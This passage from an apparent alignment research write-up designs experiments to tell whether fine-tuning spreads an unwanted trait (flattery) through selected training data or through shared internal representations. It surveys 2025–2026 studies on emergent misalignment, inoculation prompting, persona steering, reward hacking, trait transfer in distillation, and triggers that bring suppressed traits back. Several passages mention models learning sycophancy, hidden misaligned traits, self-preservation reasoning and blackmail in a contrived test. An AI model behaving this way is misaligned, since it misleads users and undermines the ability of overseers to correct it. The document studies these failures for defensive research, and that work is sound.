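In the developer's matched kept set, 30% of the answers are flattering, the same rate as in the pool. Her judge rated the other 70% plain, but an instruction to flatter might still make some plain answers slightly more probable than others, and choosing for confidence may have favoured those more probable answers. Their effect would be part of the 5 points that she provisionally attributes to shared representations.

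She can look for such a bias with the scoring rule from logit-linear selection. Using her own model, she would compute how much an instruction to flatter raises the log-probability of each plain answer, divide by the answer's length, and compare the average in the kept set with the average in the pool. A clear difference would mean the two sets aren't balanced as measured by her model, regardless of the judge's results.

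But she can't define B content as everything this score detects. Any answer that makes flattery more probable must overlap with flattery somewhere in the model, so if overlap counted as content, all spillover would be selection-mediated by definition and the question would have no answer. The size of each route therefore depends on which judge scored the text and how closely. Matching on a judge's scores removes the B content that the judge can recognise, but the model may still learn about B from what remains.

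## Experiments that vary which outputs are kept

The developer can measure both drift and the interaction between the two routes by fine-tuning four copies of the original model. Comparing one matched kept set with one unmatched set can't isolate either effect. She trains each copy on 297 answers from her pool of 1,000, so all four get about the same amount of training.

### Four ways to keep 297 answers

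The random arm selects answers without regard to either trait. The extra-flattery arm raises the share of flattering answers but not the share of confident ones. The matched arm keeps only confident answers, selected so that 30% are flattering, as in the pool. The unmatched arm draws at random from the confident answers, as the original filter did, so 48% of its answers are flattering.

| Arm | Confident, flattering | Confident, plain | Hesitant, flattering | Hesitant, plain | Share confident (A) | Share flattering (B) | Flattery after training |
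|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57 | 62 | 32 | 146 | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Extra flattery | 57 | 62 | 86 | 92 | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| Matched | 89 | 208 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 37% |
| Unmatched | 143 | 154 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 48% | 50% |

The matched arm limits how large the sets can be, because 70% of its answers must be plain and the pool has only 208 answers that are both confident and plain. In the extra-flattery arm, adding flattering answers at random would raise the share of confident answers from 40% to 46%, since flattering answers tend to be confident. To avoid this, the developer takes the random set and replaces 54 plain hesitant answers with 54 flattering hesitant ones.

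The last column gives invented results on test prompts from outside the pool, where the model flattered 30% of the time before training. They yield four quantities:

- Drift is 31 − 30 = 1 point.
- Extra flattery in the training text, without extra confidence, adds 40 − 31 = 9 points.
- Extra confidence, without extra flattery, adds 37 − 31 = 6 points.
- The interaction is 50 − 40 − 37 + 31 = 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, the unmatched arm would reach 46%, but it reaches 50%.

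The interaction has at least two possible explanations. Learning confidence may make the model pick up flattery faster. Alternatively, the model may learn flattery more effectively from confident answers than from hesitant ones, and the 54 extra flattering answers are hesitant in the extra-flattery arm but confident in the unmatched arm.

The random arm controls for the prompts, the writer and the number of training steps, much as the neutral datasets of Hunter and colleagues control for fine-tuning in general. But it doesn't teach the model a new trait, and flattery might rise whenever a model learns one. A fifth arm could test this by selecting for an unrelated trait, such as brevity, with flattery again matched to the pool. Hahm and colleagues ran a similar control, fine-tuning the models they had trained on documents about fictitious characters on alternative behaviours. Whether the untargeted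 behaviour emerged depended on which behaviour they had trained.

### Why the split depends on the order

Flattery is 19 points higher in the unmatched arm than in the random arm. The developer can split this increase into parts by changing one thing at a time, but the size of each part depends on what she changes first.

If she makes the answers confident first and then lets flattery rise, the figure goes from 31% to 37% to 50%, so confidence adds 6 points and the extra flattery adds 13. If she raises flattery first, it goes from 31% to 40% to 50%, so the extra flattery adds 9 points and confidence adds 10. Shared representations, which account for the confidence share, explain less than a third of the increase in the first order and more than half in the second. The estimates differ because the 4-point interaction between the two changes is counted with whichever comes second.

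The definition of selection-mediated spillover puts confidence first, so the selection-mediated part is 50 − 37 = 13 points. This order suits a developer deciding whether to balance her data, but someone deciding whether to alter the model's representations might prefer the other order. Dividing the interaction equally would give 11 and 8 points, but this is also a convention. Readers can make either calculation if all four rates are published.

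The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the effects added in log-odds rather than percentage points, the unmatched arm would reach 46.6% instead of 46%, which makes little difference here. For a trait that goes from 1% to 5%, the choice of scale could create or remove an interaction.

### Holding the prompts constant

The matched arm has the right overall share of flattery, but it includes too many answers to opinion questions, and too few of those answers flatter. In the earlier breakdown, half of the pool's answers were to opinion questions and half to factual ones. About 210 of the 297 matched answers, or 71%, would be to opinion questions. Only 37% of those would flatter, compared with 48% of the pool's answers to opinion questions.

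To fix this, the developer has to match the rate of flattery within each kind of question. Flattery makes up 12% of the factual answers in the pool, and only 76 confident factual answers are plain, so she can keep at most 86 factual answers. With 86 opinion answers added, the set shrinks from 297 to 172. Matching within every prompt would shrink the set further, because some prompts have no answer that is both confident and plain. She would have to drop those prompts from every arm, and her result would apply only to the rest.

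*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) shows how much a filter can change which prompts remain in the training data. The researchers gave biased teacher models and unbiased controls the same 60 prompts and applied the same filter to their output. The filter left answers to only 22, 52 and 38 prompts in three biased cases, but to all 60 in the controls. If the selection of prompts can transmit a trait, an audit could approve every remaining example and still miss it. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the transfer here, since traits also transferred in larger models whose output mostly passed the filter.

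### Length and style

Selecting for confidence may also select for short sentences, lists or a particular opening phrase. Such small regularities can affect how widely a behaviour spreads. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions outside maths. When each training response began with a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the share rose to 62.5%. Other filler sentences raised the share to at least 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this effect.

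The developer should therefore compare the arms on length, formatting and common phrases, and balance whatever differs. If she can't balance a feature of style, she can test it separately. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, for example, the biased teachers wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the base model. Control teachers wrote equally terse plans without the bias, and their students stayed near the baseline in multi-turn tests, so terseness alone couldn't have transmitted the trait.

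### Equal gains in the target trait

The matched and unmatched arms both contain only confident answers, but they may not increase the model's confidence equally. Suppose the unmatched arm raises confidence on test prompts by 30 points and the matched arm raises it by 20. If the effect on flattery grows in proportion to the gain in confidence, a matched arm that also raised confidence by 30 points would add 9 points of flattery instead of 6. The selection-mediated part would then be 10 points instead of 13.

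The simplest remedy is to measure both traits at several checkpoints and compare the arms at checkpoints where confidence has risen by the same amount. These checkpoints may come after different amounts of fine-tuning, so the random arm must be measured at the same checkpoints to track drift.

A data-selection method can appear to reduce spillover just because the model learned less. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) chose training examples that should improve a skill with little change elsewhere. In their medical setting, training on these examples raised accuracy on the target test by 1.5 points and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by 0.038. Training on random examples raised accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.069. The selected examples therefore caused a smaller total loss in TruthfulQA score, but a slightly larger loss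 per point of medical accuracy gained.

### Seeds

Every arm needs several runs, even when the data don't change. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results from repeated runs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They attribute this to noise from distributing training across processors.

Suppose the flattery rate varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the 6-point confidence effect is about 2.4 points, which makes the effect just about detectable. The interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is larger, about 3.5 points, which is almost as large as the interaction. Reducing that to 2 points would take nine runs per arm, or 36 fine-tunes in total. Testing each model on more prompts wouldn't reduce the variation between runs.

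The runs should also use different draws from the pool where possible. The matched arm allows little variation, because every draw must include all 208 plain confident answers. The spread between its runs will therefore understate how much the result depends on this particular pool.

### A second judge

The judge used to balance the answers shouldn't be the only check on them, because matching favours answers it misjudged. It flagged 192 of the confident answers as flattering. If it misses one in five flattering answers, confident or hesitant, and never flags a plain one, then 240 confident answers are flattering, including 48 of the 208 it rated plain. Among the hesitant answers, 27 of the 492 it rated plain are flattering.

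The true share of flattery is then 37.5% in the pool and 46% in the matched arm, although the judge scores both at 30%. The confident answers exceed the pool by 22.5 points, and matching has removed only about 14 of those points. The remaining excess would raise flattery in the trained model, and the developer would wrongly attribute the increase to shared representations.

A second judge that makes different errors from the first could detect the excess flattery in the kept sets before training. It should also score the trained models, because they might learn the kind of flattery that the first judge overlooks. Even two good judges would miss hidden signals that no reader recognises as flattery.

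### When confident answers nearly always flatter

Matching needs answers that show one trait without the other. Suppose the pool had 300 confident answers, of which 285 also flattered, and 15 hesitant answers that flattered. Flattery would still be at 30%, but only 15 confident answers would be free of it, so the largest matched set would have only 21 answers. Finding 208 confident answers without flattery would take a pool of about 14,000. Those answers might also be unusual, for example because they answer questions that gave the model nothing to praise. The matched arm would then show what happens when a model learns confidence from those unusual questions.

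If the traits always occur together, a larger pool doesn't help. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes such a dataset, in which every response is both in Spanish and in capital letters. To separate the traits, the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and left it out afterwards. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals. This method is useful for teaching one trait without the other, but it changes the prompts instead of the B content of the responses, so it can't replace a matched arm.

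Another option is to edit the flattery out. One task in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) pairs a reckless answer with a clean version, and both include historical background, the trait the model is meant to learn. Pairs like these would let the developer set B at any level without changing A. But someone has to write the clean versions, and if another model does it, its habits enter the training data too.

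De la Fuente and Conmy measured the effect of the rewriter. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same initial GPT-4.1 answers to make the reasons for a trait more explicit. The traits were concern for animal welfare and self-preservation. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced both traits more strongly, but the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Rewrites by Sonnet-5 also reduced that accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own. The researchers suggest that preserving accuracy depends on how closely the text resembles the student's own writing, not on how capable the rewriter is.

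The developer can reduce this problem by having the student rewrite every answer in both arms. The student would remove compliments from some answers in the matched arm and only reword all the others, so both arms would contain the rewriter's habits. It might still remove warmth or encouragement along with the compliments, or leave some flattery behind. When de la Fuente and Conmy had a model strip the self-preservation reasoning from their training answers, the rewritten answers still recommended keeping the system running and listed the costs of replacing it.

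### Matching at every step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the pool changes at every step, so the developer needs a rule that balances each new group of answers. Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, though they don't test it:

new reward = task reward − λ · B

To match B instead of suppressing it, she can choose λ so that the new reward has no covariance with B:

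λ = Cov(reward, B) / Var(B)

The earlier GRPO group had confidence scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. If the first two answers flatter, the covariance is 10 and the variance of B is 0.25, so λ is 40. The new rewards are 40, 20, 40 and 20, and the GRPO weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The flattering answers now have a total weight of zero. The more confident answer still gains probability within both the flattering and the non-flattering pair, so the model can keep learning confidence.

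A larger penalty would select against flattery and hide some of the effect of shared representations. The right value of λ changes as the model changes, so she has to recalculate it from the current answers. If all the answers in a group flatter, or none do, B has no variance and the group needs no penalty.

Each batch's rate of flattery should match that of the current pool. Forcing it back to the original 30% would remove any extra flattery that enters the pool through a shared feature, which is part of what she wants to measure. The penalty can also change how fast the model learns confidence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which falls from 22.4 to 10 in this example, so she still has to compare runs at equal gains in confidence. A run with random rewards would replace the random arm.

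She can also vary the correlation between reward and B across several runs. In the same group, penalties of 0, 20, 40 and 60 give covariances of 10, 5, 0 and −5. If she plots the rise in flattery against the covariance, the slope estimates the effect of selection, and the value at zero covariance estimates drift plus the effect of shared representations. A curved plot would suggest an interaction. The hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues was similar, but it varied hint accuracy instead of a penalty.

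A third design separates the text from the model that produced it. The developer saves all the answers from one reinforcement-learning run, then uses SFT to train two copies of a different model, one on the answers with positive weights and the other on randomly chosen answers from the same steps. If only the first copy becomes more flattering, selection by reward must have favored text that teaches flattery. If both do, a more likely source is the general habits of the model that wrote the answers, including any flattery it acquired during the run. Training separate copies on early and late answers would help to show whether it acquired any.

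A failure to reproduce the spillover would be hard to interpret, because SFT can't use the answers that the original run made less probable, and the second model may respond differently to the same text. Training a fresh copy of the original model on the answers would remove the problem of differences between models.

### Published studies that edit data and retrain

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study of matched selection on dispositions, although one would be easy to miss because the terminology varies. Researchers have run parts of the design in several studies.

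Jung and colleagues come closest. They select a subset of a pool for a target skill, limit the effect on other behaviour, and compare the result with random subsets of the same size over three seeds. For a small parameter change Δθ, they approximate the change in the model's outputs on a set of reference prompts as

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive those outputs are to movement in each direction of parameter space. The method selects examples whose combined gradient improves the target skill as much as possible while keeping this quantity within a set limit.

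In one setting, the researchers kept 15% of about 20,000 coding examples. Training on this subset raised the pass rate on a coding test by 13.2 points, about the same as training on a random subset (13.6 points). A stereotyping score rose by 0.15 with the selected subset and by 0.54 with the random one, but the standard deviations across seeds were 0.5 to 0.7, so this difference could easily be chance.

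The method can't separate the two routes, because it limits B through gradients rather than by matching content. A plain answer whose gradient overlaps with flattery uses up the budget just as a flattering answer does. A developer could compare a subset matched by a judge with one that also stays within the gradient budget. If flattery rose less after training on the second subset, with equal gains in confidence, some of the spillover left after judge matching must have come from answers the judge rated as balanced.

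In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed the make-up of a training set to remove an unintended association. The open model Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't. The researchers traced this to about 250 training examples in the same question format that correctly rejected false claims, such as James Watt inventing the airplane.

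They then trained models with different numbers of these examples and of true claims answered correctly. Removing the rejections and adding correct answers each made the models less likely to reject true claims. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the target behaviour stayed high while the unwanted one varied, as the matched comparison requires. Adding counterexamples is also a practical alternative to discarding answers when the pool has few plain, confident ones.

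But the researchers varied the number of examples instead of selecting outputs for a trait. As with insecure code, the route also depends on how one defines B. The spillover comes from generalisation if B is rejecting true claims, since none of the 250 examples does that, but every example contains B if B is contradicting the user. The experiments covered only SFT, and Murray and colleagues have preliminary evidence that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such behaviours.

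Nadkarni and colleagues edited documents from the initial training of OLMo 2 models and repeated that part of the training. In one experiment, they changed the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This reduced gender bias in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, over three runs each. The edit resembles the extra-flattery arm because it changes one feature of the text and leaves most of the rest unchanged. But the documents had not been selected for another trait, so the experiment has no counterpart to the confident arms.

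Their experiments on factual knowledge show how hard it is to find all the text that teaches something. To stop a model learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced every document in the preceding batch that mentioned both Paris and France. Over five runs, accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term suppressed the learning completely but required replacing 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. A developer who removes only the obvious compliments may likewise leave much of the text that teaches flattery.

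Other studies select data by the unwanted trait alone, without holding a target trait constant. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that training an OLMo 3 model on only the "safer" half of a set of conversations made it safer than training on the whole set. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* ranked preference data by its estimated contribution to a harmful behaviour, then repeated DPO after removing the top 30,000 pairs or swapping their preferred and rejected answers. Swapping gives a cleaner comparison with the unmodified dataset because it keeps the prompts and the number of pairs the same. The related paper, *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026), argues for studying behaviours that arise in realistic training, since narrow fine-tuning can leave artefacts that make a behaviour unusually easy to detect.

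Filtering out B altogether also differs from matching it. One baseline in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) removes every example of reward hacking from an SFT dataset in which half the examples contain it. This lowers the rate of B to zero instead of to the pool's rate, so it could counteract a shared representation as well as remove the effect of selection.

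Such filters can have surprisingly little effect. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed examples of particular behaviours from the SFT data of an OLMo 3 model and retrained it with a rank-64 adapter. Bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid all changed little, while refusal changed more.

These results count against the simplest version of the selection route, in which a model shows a trait because a few identifiable examples contain it. They don't establish that shared representations are the cause, because the original model may already have had the trait, the filter may have missed some of it, or it may have transferred from the teacher model, which wrote the answers. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* attributes two such traits in a Gemini model, confusion about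 dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to unexpected transfer from the teacher.

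## Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the representation

Varying the kept answers shows how much flattery comes from selection, but not what inside the model causes the rest. To study the rest, the developer can train on the same answers while changing the model's activations, changing the prompts that accompany the answers, or penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. Researchers developed most of these methods in 2025 to prevent side effects such as emergent misalignment, and several do so well. They are less useful for distinguishing selection from shared representations, because most of them would reduce flattery whichever caused it.

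### Adding a trait's direction during training

A persona vector is an activation direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025), along with preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning to stop a model from acquiring the trait. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute the vector for evil. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one asking it to be evil and the other asking it to be helpful. A judge keeps only the answers in which the prompts had the intended effect. Like the flattery direction, the vector e at a given layer is the difference between the average activations over the two kinds of answer.

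During fine-tuning, the researchers add the vector e, scaled by α, to the layer's activations h. They leave the vector out when they test the model.

An invented example shows why adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose the model's activations lie at 1 along the flattery direction, and the training answers are easiest to reproduce at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the activations by 2. If the developer adds 2 with the vector instead, the weights don't have to change, and the activations return to 1 when she removes it. If she adds 4, the activations start at 5 and training lowers them to 3. Removing the vector then leaves them at −1, and the model flatters less than the original. If she subtracts 2, the activations start at −1 and training raises them to 3, so they end at 5 when she stops subtracting.

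In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. When they steered the model away from a misaligned persona during training, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions left the rate at or below 24%, and the result held for three training seeds. According to Nadaf's summary of their explanation, the optimiser compensates for subtracting the persona.

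Selection and shared representations could each put the training answers at 3 on the flattery scale. Many of the answers may flatter (selection), or confident answers may be easier to produce when the flattery direction is active (shared representations). In both cases, adding the flattery vector during training reduces the pressure on the model to shift in that direction. Preventative steering can therefore show that the change depends on the direction, but not why training on this data favored it.

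In their main experiment, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. Adding an evil vector reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6% on average, but the model also learned less of what the data taught. Misaligned answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, and those to medical questions from 51.7% to 29.7%. Only the models trained on code learned the narrow task about equally well with and without the vector, so the clearest result is their drop in misaligned answers to general questions, from 4.0% to 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single run.

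Steering failed in the reinforcement-learning test. Without steering, GRPO raised a smaller model's accuracy on school maths from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at strength 1, the model didn't improve, and at strength 5 its accuracy fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so steering it while it writes also changes the training data. To keep the data fixed, a developer would have to generate the answers without the vector and apply it only during the update.

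### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. If v is a direction of length 1, the method replaces the activations h with

h − (h · v)v

throughout training. Later layers then receive nothing along v, so moving the activations in that direction can't reduce the training loss, and training doesn't push them either way. The researchers obtain the directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They switch the ablation off for testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

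Nadaf used the same operation to remove a persona subspace, which eliminated both misalignment and the narrow task. The subspace overlapped substantially with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so the ablation might have worked by damaging the assistant in general. He therefore repeated the experiment without ablating the overlapping part, and misalignment was still zero.

Where one blocks the subspace also matters. When Nadaf removed it from the weight gradients instead of the activations, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The model learned the narrow task nearly as well as before (82% versus 90%). The two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer who blocked the subspace only in the weight gradients might wrongly conclude that it had no role.

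Like other ways of blocking a feature, removing the flattery direction from the activations during training should prevent flattery under either route.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts without directly editing the answers or the activations. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues separated Spanish from capital letters by telling the model during training that it always speaks Spanish. In the other paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

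The sycophancy experiment comes closest to the developer's problem. Gemma 2B Instruct was trained on maths questions in which the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. The trained model also confirmed wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Agreement and praise therefore responded to different instructions, even though every confirmation in the training data included praise.

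A simplified calculation shows how an instruction can weaken what a model learns from unchanged answers. If a model can only flatter or not flatter, SFT pushes its log-odds of flattery in proportion to

share of training answers that flatter − model's flattery rate under the training prompt

In the developer's unmatched set, the data's rate is 48% and the model's is 30%, so the push is 18 points. An instruction that raises the model's rate to 48% reduces the push to zero, and one that raises it to 90% makes the push negative. Inoculation raises the model's rate to match the data, rather than lowering the data's rate as a matched kept set does, so it can remove selection-mediated spillover without changing any answers.

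Inoculation can also work through a shared representation. If an instruction to flatter makes confident answers more probable, the model needs to change less to learn confidence. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation works even when the unwanted trait isn't visible in the training text. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned on other questions. Training it with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment. In the language experiment, every answer was visibly in Spanish. Inoculation works whether or not the trait is visible, so its success doesn't show whether selection or a shared representation caused the spillover.

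Both groups used control prompts to test a simpler explanation, that any difference between training and test prompts limits what carries over. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors limited spillover, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not. In the reward-hacking tests by Wichers and colleagues, irrelevant instructions, such as not to write in C#, were much less effective than instructions to hack.

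Wichers and colleagues also tested whether prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training work better as inoculation prompts. In four cases, the correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, no prompt elicited any reward hacking before training, yet the prompts still reduced the hacking the model learned, so elicitation before training can't fully explain why inoculation works.

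Later results on inoculation vary. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment after training on insecure code from 4.75% to zero. It reduced misalignment by only 32% to 52% in the 7-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues tested, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. Nadaf found that a suitable prompt reduced the first training step's push towards misalignment about ten times as much as a scrambled prompt of the same length, but didn't check whether the difference lasted through training.

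### When an inoculated trait returns

Inoculation may teach a model to show a trait only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models behaved well in the standard evaluation but gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. The original inoculation prompt is a poor test of this effect, because an instruction to be malicious may elicit malice from any model.

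The trait returns more strongly in contexts that resemble the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation context. Activation similarity predicted the size of this effect better than comparisons of the text alone. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word that stood for a quarantined environment. Every test prompt with a similar cue raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the original instruction or replaced the invented word with an English synonym often raised it too.

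An inoculated model may still have learned flattery even if it rarely flatters under the default prompt. The developer should also test it under other system prompts and give the same prompts to the original model for comparison. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and uses further training to make the model behave well when that prompt is used again.

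### Penalties that keep the model near its starting behaviour

A developer can also penalise changes in the model's behaviour during fine-tuning. A common form is

loss = task loss + λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The texts the developer uses to compute the penalty determine what it protects.

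Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in *Selective Generalization* (2025), using a small set of examples of good behaviour. They built the maths dataset that Wichers and colleagues later adapted. Its users never propose a wrong answer, so the assistant never confirms one. After training, the model nevertheless confirmed wrong answers about maths, capital cities and medicine, most often about maths. As with insecure code, whether the training answers contain B depends on how B is defined, because the assistant agrees with users but never with users who are wrong.

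In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect its behaviour elsewhere. Mixing these examples into the training data prevented misalignment only when they were weighted so heavily that the model learned less of the task. A KL penalty on the examples did better than more elaborate methods, though it too traded some learning for alignment. The protection was also local, in that preventing sycophancy on one kind of maths problem required examples of that same kind.

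Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training data instead. Misaligned answers to general questions fell by 90% to 92%, but the bad behaviour that the data taught also fell, by 31% to 62%. The penalty also prevented the model from learning a task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings. The model scored 0% to 1% on the three altered versions, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. A separate penalty on changes in activations at every fifth layer had almost no effect on misalignment. This is weak evidence against shared representations as a cause, because the penalty treats all directions alike and may not have been strong enough in the few that matter.

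None of these results distinguishes selection from shared representations as the cause of spillover. A penalty on prompts that tend to draw flattery directly limits changes in flattery, whatever would have caused them. A penalty on the training answers makes both confidence and any extra flattery harder to learn. Azarbal and colleagues also removed the part of each training gradient parallel to gradients on the good examples. To first order, this stops the update from changing the model's probabilities on those examples, but it does so for flattering training answers as well as confident ones.

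### Removing the direction after training

Subtracting the flattery direction from the finished model can't identify the cause of the spillover either. Even if the subtraction returned flattery to its original rate, selection could still be the cause, because training on many flattering answers could have shifted the model along the same direction.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for finding features that differ between a model and its fine-tuned version. Some of the paper's ten fine-tuned models had learned false facts from documents that asserted them. Another had acquired a hidden preference from number sequences in which no reader would find it. In both cases, the researchers found features that they could use to change the behaviour. Being able to steer a trait is therefore little evidence of whether the training text contained it.

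Partial success is just as ambiguous. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21% to 10% by removing a model's own persona direction. The remaining misalignment could come from selection or from a shared feature that the direction missed, or the intervention could have been too weak.

### Crossing the kept sets with the intervention

The remedy is to train on matched and unmatched sets, each with and without the intervention. In the earlier four-arm experiment, flattery was 6 points higher in the matched arm than in the random arm, and 19 points higher in the unmatched arm. The table gives the rises to expect if the developer blocks a direction throughout training, with the same block in the random arm:

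| Effect of the block | Matched set | Unmatched set |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 6 | 19 |
| Removes nothing relevant | 6 | 19 |
| Removes only the effect of learning confidence | 0 | 9 to 13 |
| Removes only the effect of extra flattery in the text | 6 | 6 to 10 |
| Removes flattery however the model learns it | 0 | 0 |
| Halves all learning | about 3 | about 9 or 10 |

The ranges allow for the 4-point interaction, which may or may not remain after the block. If the developer used only the unmatched set, a rise of 9 or 10 points would be compatible with three effects. The developer can tell them apart with the matched set, where the rise would be 0, 6 or about 3 points.

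A good candidate for blocking is a feature that is more active on plain confident answers than on plain hesitant ones, and that raises flattery when the developer adds it to the original model. Blocking the flattery direction itself is less useful because it will probably give zeros in both columns, which can't distinguish the routes.

If blocking that feature removes the rise in the matched arm and leaves most of the extra rise in the unmatched arm, the developer has good evidence for a shared representation. The result would also count against the explanation that flattery her judge missed in the matched set caused the rise there. Missed flattery should act on the model much as visible flattery does, so its effect should remain after the block.

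### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a general framework for such experiments. It divides the effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen intermediate variable (the mediator), and a direct effect, which doesn't.

Researchers often change a language model's representations by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which Gemma-2-27B has to name the capital of the country where a city lies. The researchers replaced the output of two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, with their output on a prompt that asked for a telephone code and mentioned a university in another country. Although this second prompt didn't ask for a capital, the capital of its country entered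 the model's ten most probable answers at least 73% of the time, so the two heads must carry information about the country.

For fine-tuning, the cause is the choice of training set. Let x be 0 for the random set and 1 for the unmatched set. Let M(x) be the activity of the shared feature after training on set x, and Y(x, m) the rate of flattery after training on set x if the developer holds the feature at level m. Then

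total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. To estimate Y(1, M(0)), the developer can run the model from the unmatched arm on test prompts while replacing the feature's activity with its activity in the random arm's model on the same text. Setting the feature to zero would be a different intervention, since the feature is probably active to some extent in the random arm too.

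Suppose this lowers flattery in the unmatched arm from 50% to 42%. The total effect of 19 points then consists of a direct effect of 11 and an indirect effect of 8. Flattering training answers may also have made the shared feature more active, so we can't attribute the 11 points to selection and the 8 to shared representations.

If holding the feature at the same level lowers the matched arm's rate from 37% to 32%, the feature accounts for 5 of the 6 points that come from learning confidence. In the unmatched arm it accounts for 8 points, so 3 of them come from the extra flattery in the text. Selection and the shared feature are successive steps in producing those 3 points, so a mediation analysis of the unmatched arm alone would misattribute them.

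### Assumptions that are likely to fail

Such an analysis assumes that the intervention changes only the mediator. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report a clear violation of this assumption in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three open models on data that taught them to hallucinate, and added a hallucination vector during training. Even at the highest vector strength, the models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 61% to 22% in a Llama model and from 91% to 6% in the larger of two Qwen models. Most of this drop occurred at strengths where hallucination scores were still above 96%.

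The vector may have partly reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which seem to have made the models less likely to refuse. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not test a random vector for comparison, so adding any vector might produce some of the effect. Even so, a developer who steered with a flattery vector could reduce flattery by making the model more cautious in general.

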